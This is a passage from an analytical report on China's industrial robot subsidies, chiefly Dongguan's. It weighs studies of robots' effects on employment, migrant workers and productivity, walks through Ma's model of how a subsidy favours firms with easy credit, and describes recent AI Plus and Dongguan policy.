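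The most surprising employment gain is among rural migrants, whose jobs seem easiest to automate. Qi, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *机器人真的取代农民工了吗？* ("Have Robots Really Replaced Migrant Workers?"), used an annual government survey of migrants from 2013 to 2018. They adjusted each city's migrant employment rate for differences in age, schooling and similar traits. One standard deviation more exposure to robots raised the rate by 0.35 standard deviations, or about 0.9 percentage points on an average of 84.7 percent. The gain in percentage points is small because the rate varied little between cities.

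They suggest that robots break complicated jobs into simple ones that migrants can do. Where a skilled worker might once have tested circuit boards, for example, an ordinary worker can now read a gauge. This fits the Dongguan helmet factory, where a novice could learn to run the cutting robot in three days. It also fits their finding that migrants' average pay fell by roughly 94 yuan for the same rise in exposure, although that estimate is statistically weak.

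The survey covers only migrants who have lived in their destination city for at least a month, so the employment rate can rise because jobless migrants leave. In a typical city, 847 of every 1,000 migrants have jobs. If 11 of the 153 without jobs went home, the rate would rise by 0.9 points without anyone being hired. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that they measured the employment rate, not the number of jobs. They tested whether exposed cities were drawing workers away from nearby cities and found no sign of it, but that test does not show whether jobless migrants left the survey.

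*The Impact of Robot Application on Labor Participation*, by Wang, Wang and Wei (August 2026), is the newest study and finds the largest gain. Using the China Labor Dynamics Survey for 2012, 2014 and 2016, it estimates that 10 percent more robots raised an individual's labour force participation by 2.31 percent. It attributes this to new jobs, better working conditions and a better match between skills and work, and finds clearer effects for women and for people in good health. If the estimate held nationally, doubling the number of robots would raise participation by about 17 percent, and nothing close to that happened. At most, the estimate describes a difference between cities, part of which may exist because robots went to places that were already attracting people into work.

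### Slower hiring at listed companies

Song and Zuo studied 1,156 manufacturers listed on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges between 2011 and 2019. They estimated each company's exposure to robots from the number of robots in its industry and how many of its staff were production workers in 2011. Doubling a company's exposure lowered its yearly job growth by about 1.8 percentage points. Job growth averaged 4.8 percent a year, so the typical listed company was still adding jobs, but more slowly than it otherwise would have.

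Song and Zuo found that about 60 percent of the effect came from companies adding fewer jobs and 40 percent from companies cutting more. The split was closer to even when they used South Korea's robots as the instrument. In both cases, much of the job loss came from companies not hiring people, as when the helmet factory's manager stopped recruiting replacements.

Research staff lost about three times as much as production workers, and managers were unaffected. This casts some doubt on the other results, because factory robots do jobs like welding and packing, not research. Song and Zuo suggest this is because researchers change jobs easily. Another possibility is that their exposure measure also picked up trouble in the industries that automated fastest.

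### Why the results disagree

| Study | Years | Who or what they followed | Where exposure was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giuntella and colleagues | 2010–16 | People with wage jobs in 2010 | Employment fell by 5.4 points |
| Song and Zuo | 2011–19 | Listed manufacturers | Job growth slowed |
| Ma and colleagues | 2010–16 | Cities losing exports | Employment fell less |
| Lin and Li | 2005–15 | Cities | Factory share rose, service share fell |
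| Qi and colleagues | 2013–18 | Migrants living in the city | Employment rate rose by 0.9 points |
| Wang and colleagues | 2012–16 | Individuals | Participation rose |

**The years studied** do not fully explain why the findings differ. Robots could plausibly create jobs while they are rare and remove them later, and Lin and Li's data start in 2005. But Giuntella and colleagues disagree with both Ma and colleagues and Wang and colleagues about nearly the same years. Ma and colleagues also extended their data to 2019 and still found that robots protected employment.

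**The unit of study** probably matters more. Giuntella and colleagues followed people who already had jobs in 2010. If a factory replaces a 45-year-old press operator with a lower-paid 20-year-old newcomer, as the owner of the Dongguan door factory set out to do, the operator counts as a loss in Giuntella's data. The city's employment does not change, and Qi and colleagues may record a gain if the newcomer is a migrant. Giuntella and colleagues got similar results when they included workers of all ages and sectors, but none of these studies has compared existing workers with newcomers in the same data.

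**Firms that adopted robots may have grown at their rivals' expense.** Wu and Sun (2025), in *Little to Lose*, cite research on France and Spain, where firms that adopted robots gained workers and the losses fell mainly on competitors that did not. Lin and Li cite a study by Li Lei and colleagues, which found that Chinese firms using robots between 2000 and 2013 employed more people. Song and Zuo's measure would also capture losses at firms without robots, since it counts a company as exposed if the rest of its industry is automating. Growth at rivals' expense would also reconcile their result with the 5.8 percent rise in large firms' employment that the other Ma found after cities introduced subsidies. None of the studies in the table covers both the adopters and their rivals, so for China this is still a good guess.

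Migrants who leave can make a city look healthier than it is. Giuntella and colleagues tested for this most thoroughly. They found no clear effect of robots on where people worked, and their main results held when they gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out of the survey. Ma and colleagues also report that migration does not explain their result. Qi and colleagues' finding is the easiest to explain by migrants leaving, and their tests do not rule out that explanation.

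The evidence is fairly good that older and less educated workers lost out where robots spread fastest. The evidence on total local employment is much weaker, and the effect could be slightly positive or negative.

### Robots in general, not subsidised robots

None of the six studies in the table distinguishes subsidized robots from unsubsidized ones. Two cities with the same industries have the same exposure, even if one refunds a quarter of the price of every robot and the other refunds nothing. Using robot adoption abroad as an instrument makes this worse, because the method is designed to exclude any adoption caused by Chinese policy. Ma and colleagues counted robots imported by 2010, four years before Dongguan's plan, so their results cannot cover robots bought under the campaigns. They checked whether robot subsidies could explain their findings and found little support for this.

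The campaigns also paid for many machines that the IFR does not count as robots, probably including most of Dongguan's 76,000.

Subsidised robots may have eliminated more jobs than the average robot. A robot that a factory buys only because of the subsidy replaces workers but hardly lowers the factory's costs, so the factory has little room to cut prices and win the extra sales that would create new work. A robot that the factory would have bought anyway may save it a lot of money. This argument follows from basic economics, but nobody has tested it on the Chinese campaigns.

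If firms would have bought most of the subsidised robots anyway, studies of robots in general are a reasonable guide to how those robots affected workers. But in that case the subsidy itself had little effect on workers.

### Returning to the home province

Huang expected many displaced workers to end up in insecure service jobs or back in the countryside. The closest test of this is *机器人应用对就业转移的影响* ("The Effect of Robot Use on Employment Migration") by Liu and Wang (2025). They use 2014 to 2018 data from the Peking University survey that Giuntella and colleagues also used, and examine whether robots in a person's *home* city affected where that person worked.

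Over a two-year period, about 3.5 percent of people came back from a job in another province and 3.0 percent left for one. Liu and Wang found that workers, mostly those with low or medium skills, were more likely to return from other provinces when their home areas had more robots. They attribute this to robots helping factories in poorer regions grow, which narrowed the gaps between provinces in wages and the number of companies. They found no clear effect in eastern China or in the biggest cities, where scarce land leaves factories less room to expand as they become more productive.

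The effect is small. Liu and Wang's estimates imply that raising a city's exposure from the average for people who left their province to the average for those who stayed would increase the share returning by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Their model also treats leaving and returning as opposite ends of one scale and estimates a single effect for both, so the result could partly reflect fewer people leaving home.

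Liu and Wang's result is also not a count of workers who went home because robots replaced them. If a robot replaces a packer in Dongguan and she returns to Anhui, the data include her return, but Liu and Wang relate it to the robots in Anhui. To test Huang's prediction, a researcher would have to relate returns to the robots in the city that the migrants left.

Economists also disagree about whether robots attract migrants. Liu and Wang cite two conflicting studies. Wei Xiahai and colleagues found that migrants were more likely to move to cities with many robots, while Chen Yuanyuan and colleagues found in census data that robots reduced the rate at which migrants arrived. Liu and Wang's idea about land might explain some of the disagreement, if factories in crowded cities use robots to replace people while factories elsewhere use them to grow.

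### Why migrants worry less than locals

Shortly before the pandemic, Wu and Sun surveyed more than 2,400 production workers and 600 companies in 19 Guangdong cities. Most of the workers were relaxed about automation. About 36 percent said their department had introduced industrial robots. Among workers who had seen automation in their unit, 28 percent reported a rise in pay and 7 percent a fall. Two percent of all the workers surveyed had been laid off or moved to another post because of new technology in the previous two years, and 87 percent of the companies said they had laid off no one through automation.

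Workers mostly described how automation had changed conditions on the shop floor. Among those who had experienced it, 63 percent said their work had become less strenuous and 5 percent said more strenuous, while 54 percent said it had become less dangerous and 7 percent said more dangerous. Factories also installed air conditioning for machines that need clean, cool air, which gave workers relief from Guangdong's summer heat. About 47 percent of workers thought a machine could take over their job within five to ten years.

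These figures look much better than those of Giuntella and colleagues, partly because Wu and Sun surveyed only people who still had jobs. They acknowledge this but think it mattered little because about 90 percent of the companies were short of staff at the time. One state-owned maker of car electronics lost 50 to 60 percent of its production workers every year. Where turnover is that high, many of the people who lose out are those who never get hired, and a factory survey misses them. Some workers may also have been guarded in their answers because a government bureau distributed the questionnaires.

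Migrant workers were less worried than local workers about losing their jobs to machines, even though migrants often have weaker contracts and fewer benefits. China's household registration system, *hukou*, ties a person's access to public services to a home town, usually the parents', so migrants are outsiders in the cities where they work.

Wu and Sun's explanation is that migrants had less to lose. One migrant told them that a state school at home cost 47 yuan a year, while the cheapest private school in the city cost 6,000 yuan a term. Migrants had already moved once for work, and many still had land at home. They described ride-hailing, food delivery and selling insurance as realistic alternatives. Local workers had better jobs, which were harder to replace, and they were less willing to move.

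To test this, Wu and Sun asked workers how easily they could find another job with similar pay. Migrants were more optimistic than locals, and more optimistic workers worried less about robots. This optimism accounted for about 30 percent of the difference in worry between migrants and locals. The whole difference was modest, about the same as that associated with one more stage of education. The other 70 percent may come from land, family ties or something the survey did not measure.

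The rules that protect local workers also make them more expensive. In Shenzhen, an employer had to pay 6 percent of a local worker's salary for medical insurance but could pay 0.5 percent or less for a migrant. A company therefore saves more by automating a local worker's job than a migrant's. Wu and Sun think this could become a problem for city governments that promote automation, because migrants who lose their jobs can move away, while unhappy locals stay and may protest.

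## Whether productivity rose

Xinhua reported that Dongguan's subsidised machines had freed 200,000 workers and raised productivity 2.5-fold. Part of the productivity claim can be tested, because a line with 2.5 times the output per worker needs 60% fewer workers to make the same quantity of goods.

### What the 2.5-fold claim can describe

If the 200,000 freed workers were 60 percent of the original staff, the automated lines once employed about 333,000 people. Dongguan's large industrial firms had roughly 2.5 to 3.4 million workers, so those lines employed 10 to 13 percent of them. That is close to the 11 to 14 percent that the Guangdong survey implied for firms that had begun to automate, so the claim is believable for the automated lines.

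Output per worker cannot have risen 2.5-fold across Dongguan. If large firms had achieved that by cutting 60 percent of their jobs, at least 1.5 million people would have lost their jobs there. If the firms had kept everyone and produced 2.5 times as much, they would have added about 680 billion yuan of value a year, more than the city's entire economy produced in 2015.

Evidence from single tasks supports the claim that productivity rose. Output per worker rose about 2.7-fold when robots took over cutting at the helmet factory. On the line that Sharif and Huang saw shrink from 20 people to three, output per worker would have risen almost sevenfold if total output stayed the same.

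The city's own target was much lower, a rise of about 38 percent in output per worker at large firms between 2013 and 2016. If all 200,000 freed workers had left these firms and output had not changed, output per worker would have risen by only 6 to 9 percent. The rest would have had to come from higher sales, higher prices or the closure of weak factories.

It is unclear whether the city reached the target. In its December 2016 review of local manufacturing, the Dongguan government listed value added, patents and robots but not output per worker. Its targets for 2017, *东莞市2017年国民经济和社会发展计划主要指标*, set growth in output per worker at about 8 percent, below the 11 percent a year that the 2014 plan required, and leave the level blank. The city also planned for large firms' value added to grow by 7.5 percent, which implies that it expected them to have nearly as many workers at the end of 2017 as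 at the start. That is a strange forecast during a drive to replace workers with machines, unless officials expected the firms to keep most of the workers whose jobs were automated.

Even clearly meeting this target would have been weak evidence that factories used their resources better, because output per worker leaves out the cost of the machine. Xinhua reported that a Dongguan mould maker's machines cost more than 1.5 million yuan each on average. Graduates of a local technical college earned a little over 6,000 yuan a month, or about 72,000 a year. Suppose a factory replaces three such workers with one worker and one 1.5-million-yuan machine that lasts ten years, and its output stays the same. Its yearly cost rises from 216,000 yuan to 222,000, while output per worker triples. Total factor productivity (TFP), which counts machines as well as people, would not rise.

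A city's average output per worker can also rise without any factory improving. If a factory where each worker produces 100,000 yuan survives and one of the same size where each produces 60,000 closes, the average rises from 80,000 to 100,000. Replacing regular staff with agency workers also raises the average, because agency workers are on another company's payroll.

Other problems make measured output per worker too low. Dongguan measured it in yuan, and a factory that makes goods for a foreign brand may have to pass its savings on to the brand. A manager told Sharif and Huang that a motorcycle helmet that costs 25 dollars to make can sell for up to six times as much. If the brand responds to automation by paying 10 percent less per helmet, part of the real improvement does not appear in Dongguan's figures and instead benefits the brand or its customers. The city's factories were in a weak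 position to resist such price cuts. Their value added was only about 22 percent of their output, compared with about 35 percent in advanced economies.

### Factories that bought robots

A simple comparison of factories with and without robots would make existing advantages look like effects of the robots, because the better factories usually buy robots first. *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, a study of French firms from 1994 to 2013, found that before firms imported robots, they were already larger and more productive than others in the same narrow industry, employed more managers and engineers, and were expanding.

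Li, Jin and Cheng (2024), in *Unleashing the power of industrial robotics on firm productivity*, tried to account for existing differences between Chinese manufacturers that adopted robots and those that did not. They matched adopters with firms that looked equally likely to adopt robots but did not, then compared how each group's productivity changed. They estimated that robots raised total factor productivity (TFP) by about 10 percent, so a factory that had been making 100 million yuan of goods could make 110 million with the same people and equipment. The gains were larger for robots that could do several jobs, and in the car, plastics and chemicals, and metal industries.

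The gain was strongest in the first two years and was not statistically significant from the third year on. It may have faded, or the researchers may have had too few firms with three years of data to measure it well. Li and colleagues also found that large firms without robots became more productive when others in their industry and city adopted them. If some of those firms were in the comparison group, the 10 percent estimate is too low, and part of the apparent fading came from those firms catching up.

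A less encouraging explanation is that a big contract can raise a factory's measured TFP and lead it to buy robots at the same time. The factory runs its existing lines harder to fill the order, so it gets more output from the same equipment. When the rush ends, productivity returns to normal, leaving a measured gain that lasts two years. Matching on past characteristics does not solve this, because the contract arrives after those characteristics are measured.

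Yang, Inui and Kim (2023), in *The Impact of Robot Imports on the Performance of Chinese Firms*, combined a database of industrial firms with customs records and found that importing robots had no significant effect on productivity. Firms that imported robots did produce more, employ more people and sell more abroad at higher prices. Because customs records identify only direct importers, a factory that bought a Japanese robot through a Chinese dealer would count as having none. Including such factories in the comparison group pushes the estimate towards zero.

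The Chinese study covering the longest period, *Impact of the application of industrial robots in China* (Zhao, 2025), found that robots raised total factor productivity (TFP) significantly. It used data on large industrial firms from 2006 to 2023, which cover the campaigns and the years before them. The effect was stronger in labour-intensive and heavy industry and weaker in state-owned firms. It was also stronger in industries with little competition, but this could reflect higher prices rather than higher productivity, since researchers usually calculate TFP from sales, and a firm with few rivals can raise its sales by charging more.

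*Picking Winners?* (Branstetter, Li and Ren, 2022) describes two evaluations of Innofund, a Chinese grant programme for small technology firms. Guo, Guo and Jiang matched recipients with similar firms and found that the grants led to more patents, exports and sales of new products. Wang, Li and Furman used the programme's internal records to compare applicants just above the funding cutoff with those just below it (a regression discontinuity), and found no effect on patents, survival or venture funding. The officials who chose the winners could probably see strengths that the matching did not account for. Factory owners deciding whether to buy robots also know things about their business that no database records, and such unrecorded differences are more likely to have raised Li and colleagues' 10 percent estimate than lowered it.

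Researchers can keep firms' own decisions to buy robots from distorting the results by measuring a company's exposure to robots instead of its purchases, since a single company can do little to change its industry's robot count. *The Green Side of the Machine* (2026) used this approach for listed Chinese firms between 2012 and 2023. More exposed firms produced more per unit of energy, and the effect was larger among "superstar" firms. Like output per worker, output per unit of energy ignores all other inputs.

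*Robots and Green Total Factor Productivity* (2026), which covers 286 Chinese cities, found that robots significantly lowered "green" TFP, which also accounts for energy use and pollution. It attributes this to manufacturing crowding into the same places and to robots displacing environmental spending. The effect was significant in developed, industrialised regions, where robot subsidies were also most common.

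Together, these studies make it likely that robots raised TFP at many of the factories that bought them, though the size of the gain is uncertain. None of them separately estimates the effect of robots that factories bought only because of a subsidy, which probably raised productivity less than the others did.

### How an equal subsidy can favour strong firms

A subsidy can also change the productivity of factories that never receive it, by changing which factories get orders. Ma built an economic model to study this effect.

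Each factory in the model makes its product by completing many tasks, ordered from the easiest for a robot to the hardest. Workers are more productive relative to robots in later tasks. The owner automates every task up to the point where a robot and a worker cost the same, and people do the rest.

The cost of a robot has two parts. One is the price after the subsidy. The other is a *borrowing penalty*, which stands for the difficulty of raising money. A state bank may lend readily to a big exporter, while a small workshop has to wait years to save the price of a robot, so it behaves as if robots were more expensive than they are. In symbols, the last task that a factory automates, J, satisfies

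γ(J) = w / ((1 − τ)r + Φ)

where w is the wage, r the price of using a robot, τ the subsidy rate and Φ the factory's borrowing penalty. γ(J) is the number of robots that it takes to match one worker at task J. A lower cost on the right-hand side means a larger γ(J), so the factory automates harder tasks.

The subsidy reduces the robot price r but not the penalty Φ. If a robot's price is 1, a 20 percent subsidy saves every factory 0.2 per robot. For a factory with good credit and a penalty of 0.1, the total cost falls by 18 percent, from 1.1 to 0.9. For a factory with poor credit and a penalty of 1.0, it falls by only 10 percent, from 2.0 to 1.8.

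To see the effect on automation, suppose that the wage is also 1 and that a worker produces as much as one robot at the middle task and two at the hardest, with this number rising evenly along the row of tasks.

| | Good credit | Poor credit |
|---|---|---|
| Borrowing penalty | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Cost of a robot, before and after subsidy | 1.1 → 0.9 | 2.0 → 1.8 |
| Fall in the cost of a robot | 18% | 10% |
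| Share of tasks automated | 45% → 56% | 25% → 28% |
| Fall in the cost of the product | about 10% | about 3% |

The gap in the cost of the product is wider than the gap in the cost of robots. A factory that uses robots for half its work gains more from cheap robots than one that uses them for a quarter. (The last row assumes the simplest version of Ma's production formula, in which the share of tasks automated is also the share of costs that go on robots.)

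The factory with good credit can now undercut its rival. Ma assumes customers switch so easily that a 1 percent price cut raises orders by about 7 percent. The factory with poor credit therefore loses sales even though a subsidy lowers its costs. Ma uses this to explain why large firms grew and fewer new manufacturers appeared after cities introduced subsidies.

A subsidy can also waste resources, as in this example. At the true robot price of 1, it would be efficient for both factories to automate half their tasks. After the subsidy, the factory with good credit automates 56 percent. For the hardest of these tasks, a robot costs 11 percent more than a worker would, and taxpayers cover the difference. The factory with poor credit still uses people for more than a fifth of its tasks that robots would do more cheaply. Moving some robots from the first factory to the second would produce more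 goods at no extra cost.

Factories on average automate too little because borrowing is hard, and the subsidy brings the average closer to the efficient level. But it also does harm by widening the differences between factories in how much they automate.

### Ma's simulated results

Ma then put these factories into a larger model of the Chinese economy. In the model, people choose whether to work for a wage or run a firm, and an owner's borrowing penalty shrinks as the owner gets richer. Ma estimated the penalty from manufacturers' 2010 accounts. A firm with average assets behaved as if machinery cost about 50 percent more than it did, and a firm with twice the assets had a penalty about 43 percent smaller.

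The model's other settings match facts about Chinese industry, such as an average firm size of 58 workers and growth of 36 percent a year in the number of robots from 2010 to 2013, before the first subsidy. Ma then moved the model forward to 2017 conditions and compared the economy with and without a subsidy.

| Subsidy rate | Robot demand | Output | TFP | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +13% | +0.3% | −0.5% | +0.2% |
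| 10% | +28% | +0.6% | −1.1% | +0.2% |
| 20% | +65% | +1.2% | −2.4% | −0.6% |
| 30% | +113% | +1.7% | −4.1% | −3.2% |

With a 20 percent subsidy, average automation rises from 36 to 58 percent of the efficient level, but the spread between firms grows by 49 percent. Sales rise by 5.3 percent and employment by 2.9 percent among the top tenth of firms, while sales fall by 1.7 percent among the bottom half.

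Ma uses TFP in a narrower sense than usual, to mean how far output falls short of the most the economy could produce if its workers and machines were in the right firms. A 20 percent subsidy adds enough machinery to raise output by about 3.7 percent, but output rises by only 1.2 percent. The other two-thirds of the possible gain is lost because machines are in the wrong firms. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' finding that the typical robot buyer became 10 percent more productive, because Ma's figure includes the firms that shrank.

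Ma writes that the subsidy harms welfare once it goes above 20 percent, but the simulated results are already negative at 20. A smooth curve through them crosses zero at about 14 percent. China's average rate was 17.5 percent, so on these numbers a typical city's subsidy did slight harm. These results average welfare over all households. Ma also calculated welfare for the worst-off alone, and it fell at every rate, by 23 percent with a 20 percent subsidy. A subsidy of that size lowers wages by 1.4 percent and raises returns to savings, and every household pays the same amount towards it. People with no savings therefore earn less and pay as much as everyone else, without gaining from the higher returns.

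The numbers in the table are estimates or simulation results. Ma estimated the effects on patents, new firms and large firms from city records, and the borrowing penalty from company accounts. The figures for robot demand, output, TFP and welfare come from the simulation. Ma did not measure TFP in any city before and after it introduced a subsidy.

### How far to trust the model

*Discussion of "How Do Robot Subsidies Affect Aggregate Productivity and Firm Dispersion?"* (Su, 2025) reviewed a later version that Ma wrote with Yuxiao Hu. Su praised the paper but thought that the evidence did not yet closely match the model. Ma measured what happened to *large* firms, while the model is about firms with easy credit, which may be different firms. A fall in the number of new firms also does not prove that TFP fell. Su disagreed that early- and late-adopting cities followed parallel trends until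 2014, and saw the gap between them widening earlier.

Su's sharpest question is whether the subsidy should reduce the penalty as well as the price. Ma's formula sets the cost of a robot at the price plus the penalty minus the subsidy. If the subsidy reduced the penalty too, the cost in the example would fall from 1.1 to 0.88 for the factory with good credit and from 2.0 to 1.6 for the one with poor credit. Both costs would fall by 20 percent, so part of the unfairness would disappear. The rest would remain because the factory with good credit already uses more robots. Its product would become about 11 percent cheaper to make and its rival's about 6 percent, compared with 10 and 3 percent under Ma's formula.

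The right choice depends on when the city pays the subsidy. If it pays its share at the time of purchase, the factory borrows less and the penalty shrinks. Under Dongguan's main subsidy, the factory paid the whole price and waited for a refund, so it had to raise as much money as before. Ma's formula describes that kind of subsidy well. A city could avoid the problem by paying up front or by helping with credit instead. Halving the penalty of the factory with poor credit would cut its cost from 2.0 to 1.5, more than twice the reduction from the 20 percent subsidy. Su suggested testing subsidies aimed at firms that are small or short of credit, which the paper had not done.

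The estimate of the penalty is open to question. Ma inferred it from the fact that firms with more total assets also had more fixed assets, such as machinery, for each yuan of wages. But fixed assets are part of total assets, so a firm that uses a lot of machinery will look rich whether or not it could borrow easily. This could exaggerate how much credit depends on size, and therefore how much damage the subsidy did.

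Su also asked how much of the TFP loss comes from changes in owners' talent over time. In the model, talent drifts back towards the average, so rich owners tend to become less productive. In Ma's 2024 settings this drift is so slow that it probably matters little. The assumption that about 7 percent of households use up all their wealth at once each year may matter more. It is meant to keep the distribution of wealth stable, but it also guarantees a steady supply of talented owners with no money, whom the borrowing penalty hurts most.

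The model leaves out several things that could make subsidies look better:

- **Learning.** Robots never get better at a task because a factory has practised with them, and factories cannot copy their neighbours. Li and colleagues found signs of such copying.
- **Cheaper Chinese robots.** Robot makers improve by 8 percent a year whatever the government does, although helping them was one of the main aims of the subsidies.
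- **Exports.** All customers are in China, so one firm's gain comes largely at the expense of another Chinese firm. A Dongguan factory might really take orders from Vietnam.

The model's other omissions make the subsidies look better. In the model, everyone who does not run a firm has a job, so nobody spends months out of work after a robot replaces them. Collecting the tax that funds the subsidy costs nothing beyond the tax itself. Robot makers can also turn ordinary capital into as many robots as factories want at a fixed rate, whereas real suppliers might raise prices when orders surge and keep part of the subsidy.

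There is little reason to be confident in the size of the 2.4 percent loss, but more reason to believe the mechanism behind it, at least where firms receive the subsidy after the purchase.

### What other Chinese subsidies did

There would be reason to doubt Ma's result if subsidies usually made Chinese firms more productive. Branstetter and colleagues tested this among companies listed on China's stock exchanges, which have had to disclose their subsidies since 2007 and usually give a short reason for each. The total grew from 4 billion dollars in 2007 to 29 billion in 2018. They sorted the payments into seven types using a language-processing program and manual checks, then compared the subsidies with estimates of each company's TFP.

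Subsidies tended to go to less productive companies, whose productivity then grew more slowly. Neither payments for research nor payments for upgrading industry and equipment, the type closest to a robot subsidy, were associated with faster growth in total factor productivity. Companies that received more subsidies employed more people, whereas the robot campaign's first listed goal was to reduce staff, though these subsidies covered many other purposes. *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a summary from Stanford's SCCEI, adds that a company's size was the best predictor of whether it got money, and that the extra jobs later disappeared. It suggests that some companies may have manipulated their employment numbers to qualify.

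This evidence does not prove that the subsidies caused the slower growth. A local government may support a company because it is in trouble, in which case its productivity would have lagged anyway. Branstetter and colleagues call their analysis largely descriptive and note that money given for one purpose can free a company's own funds for another. The results do rule out a productivity boost large and reliable enough to show up despite these problems.

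Lardy found that state-owned companies received 70 percent of the subsidies paid to listed firms in 2015. In Zhao's study, robots raised total factor productivity least at state-owned firms. If the money for robots was distributed the same way, much of it went to the firms where robots helped least. But the robot subsidies may have been better targeted, since few cities reserved them for companies the government had picked.

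### The case that gains arrive late

New machines often cost a factory money before they help. Factories have to redesign their lines, scrap faulty early output and find people who can program the machines. The general manager of the mould maker that Xinhua visited complained that a new worker had broken a cutting head worth 400,000 yuan on the first day. A study that stops after two or three years could include these costs but end before the benefits appear.

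The best evidence that productivity rose comes from Ma's measurements of large firms in subsidising cities. Their sales were about 5 percent higher than in comparison cities in the year the subsidy began and about 30 percent higher five years later, when employment and assets were each about 20 percent higher. If sales grew by 30 percent while both workers and equipment grew by 20 percent, these firms were selling about 8 percent more for the same inputs, which would be a gain in productivity.

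But the five-year figures come from few cities. Ma's data on large firms end in 2020, so they cover five years only for cities that started by 2015, and just 23 cities had started by 2016. Large firms also faced fewer new competitors and may have been able to charge more, which would raise sales without any improvement in production. By contrast, Li and colleagues measured the largest gains at the start.

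Cheaper robots are a more likely source of later gains. A lower price reduces the money a factory needs up front, whereas a refund does not. In Ma's larger model, the borrowing penalty is a percentage of the robot's price, so a fall in price shrinks the penalty too and lowers every factory's cost by roughly the same percentage. Lower prices also reach cities that paid no subsidy, and they can last after the payments stop. If the campaigns helped Chinese robot makers grow and cut their prices, the benefits could eventually exceed the losses in Ma's simulation. The increase in robotics patents and the spread of Chinese brands are consistent with this, but neither shows that the subsidies made robots cheaper, since prices were already falling before the first city offered a subsidy.

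Governments often defend subsidies by arguing that a few future champions will repay the cost. *Picking winners in China* tested this idea by comparing subsidised Chinese firms with similar unsubsidised ones. Subsidies promoted innovation in higher-technology industries, but they lowered firms' economic performance in both higher- and lower-technology industries, and the results did not support the hope of a large later payoff. In shipbuilding, according to research that Branstetter and colleagues review, subsidies greatly increased Chinese shipyards' output and raised their share of the world market, but produced little increase in long-term profits or innovation and few benefits for other industries.

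Robot subsidies could still turn out better than shipbuilding subsidies, because cheaper robots lower costs in other industries, such as furniture, phones and cars, much more than cheaper ships do. To find out, researchers would need to compare the prices of Chinese and imported robots of the same type over the years and check whether the Chinese prices fell faster as more cities subsidized them.

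## How China's government now steers AI and jobs

In 2025 China's national government set numerical targets for AI adoption. A year later, after courts had begun to rule against companies that dismissed people because software could do their work, it issued guidance on limiting job losses from AI. The government promotes adoption with targets and subsidies, but to protect jobs it relies mostly on advice, along with a labour law that predates the AI boom.

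### AI Plus and the five-year plan

The State Council, China's cabinet, launched the AI Plus programme in *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025). The programme aims for wide use of AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. The Chinese text sets a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and "new-generation" smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030.

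The State Council did not say what these percentages measure, so officials could count people, companies or devices. Zhejiang Daily's *从“人机之争”到“人机协作”* (2026) cites a national internet survey in which the share of industrial firms using large AI models or agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025. A factory presumably counts as a user even if it only uses a model to draft emails.

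Dongguan's 2014 target for output per worker directly rewarded job cuts. The national adoption target is gentler on paper because a company can meet it without cutting anyone.

In June 2026 the State Council issued an employment plan, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划* (2026), under China's 15th five-year plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030. The employment plan's minimum requirement is to avoid large-scale unemployment. Meeting it would not necessarily protect any one occupation, since translators or call-centre staff could lose most of their jobs without causing unemployment on a national scale. The employment plan also promotes AI Plus, according to Global Times' *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). The plan includes programmes to create AI jobs and help displaced workers change occupation, and aims for 10 million subsidised training places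 a year.

### Dongguan after the campaign

In 2014, Dongguan put cutting staff first among its goals. In its first policy document of 2023, the city government aimed for manufacturing to employ at least 50 percent of Dongguan's workforce at the end of 2025.

Officials would only "strive" for this goal, with no penalty attached. Setting it as a share of the workforce is also an odd way to protect jobs, because a city with many migrant workers can automate a great deal and still meet it. Suppose a city has 6 million workers, 3.2 million of them in factories. If displaced factory workers move into local shops and restaurants, the share falls to the 50 percent floor after 200,000 of them have moved. If they go home to other provinces, the total workforce shrinks too, and the city can lose 400,000 factory jobs before it reaches the floor.

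Dongguan also kept promoting automation while trying to meet its employment floor. In the same document, it offered to pay up to 10 percent of the cost of new equipment, capped at 10 million yuan per project, five times the cap in its 2021 rules. It also planned to recognise at least 20 smart factories or workshops that year. The employment floor was probably meant more to keep factories in the city and limit its shift into services than to stop machines from replacing people.

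Dongguan's first document of 2025 was a set of measures for using AI in manufacturing. In April the city's industry bureau issued a robot plan, *东莞市加快智能机器人产业创新发展行动计划（2025－2027年）* (2025). By 2027 the bureau wants the local smart-robot industry to have at least 1,000 companies, with combined revenue above 100 billion yuan, and at least 50 showcase uses. Dongguan's earlier counts of robot companies ranged from 70 to 400, so the 1,000 will probably include many firms that make parts or software.

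Much of the plan concerns humanoid robots. A humanoid that worked well could take over the loading and unloading that ordinary robots left to people. The bureau wants local manufacturers and laboratories to develop control systems, dexterous hands, electronic skin and artificial muscles for these robots, and to prepare for mass production. It promises test sites, showrooms and introductions to first customers, and says good robot companies will get help with land, energy quotas, loans and school places.

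The plan contains no target for jobs gained or lost, and it does not use the old slogan either. The closest phrase, "replacing people with equipment", appears once, in reference to robots that fight fires in places like skyscrapers and petrochemical plants.

### Subsidy rates then and now

In its 2025 application guide for a national factory-upgrading pilot, the Dongguan government offers to cover up to 20 percent of a project's cost. The central government funds the pilot, and the city adds its own money.

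| Round | Highest basic rate | What qualified |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–16 | 15% | Machines replacing manual work, mainly at large industrial firms |
| December 2017 | 25% | Robots made in Dongguan, in projects of at least 5 million yuan |
| 2021 | 10% | Upgrading projects, with grants capped at 2 million yuan |
| 2023 | 10% | New equipment, with grants capped at 10 million yuan |
| 2025 | 20% | Projects of at least 50 million yuan in three industries |

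The 20 percent rate is higher than the 2014 rate but not a record. The size of the projects has changed more. The smallest qualifying project could receive 10 million yuan, whereas under the 2017 rules a 50-million-yuan project with equipment from outside Dongguan would have received 2 million. The three eligible industries are electronics, electrical machinery and general equipment. The furniture maker's 12-million-yuan project would not qualify now because it is too small and in the wrong industry.

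Companies can now claim subsidies for AI, industrial software and networks as well as robots, and must spend at least 1 million yuan on networks and software. They state on the application form how many Chinese-made robots they will use, so the old preference for Dongguan-made machines has become a national one. Using Chinese-made robots does not bring a higher subsidy rate, however.

The city also pays part of the grant once it approves the project and the rest after inspecting the finished work. This eases the main problem with the original refund, which was that it came late. But banks are unlikely to turn away a company that can plan a 50-million-yuan project.

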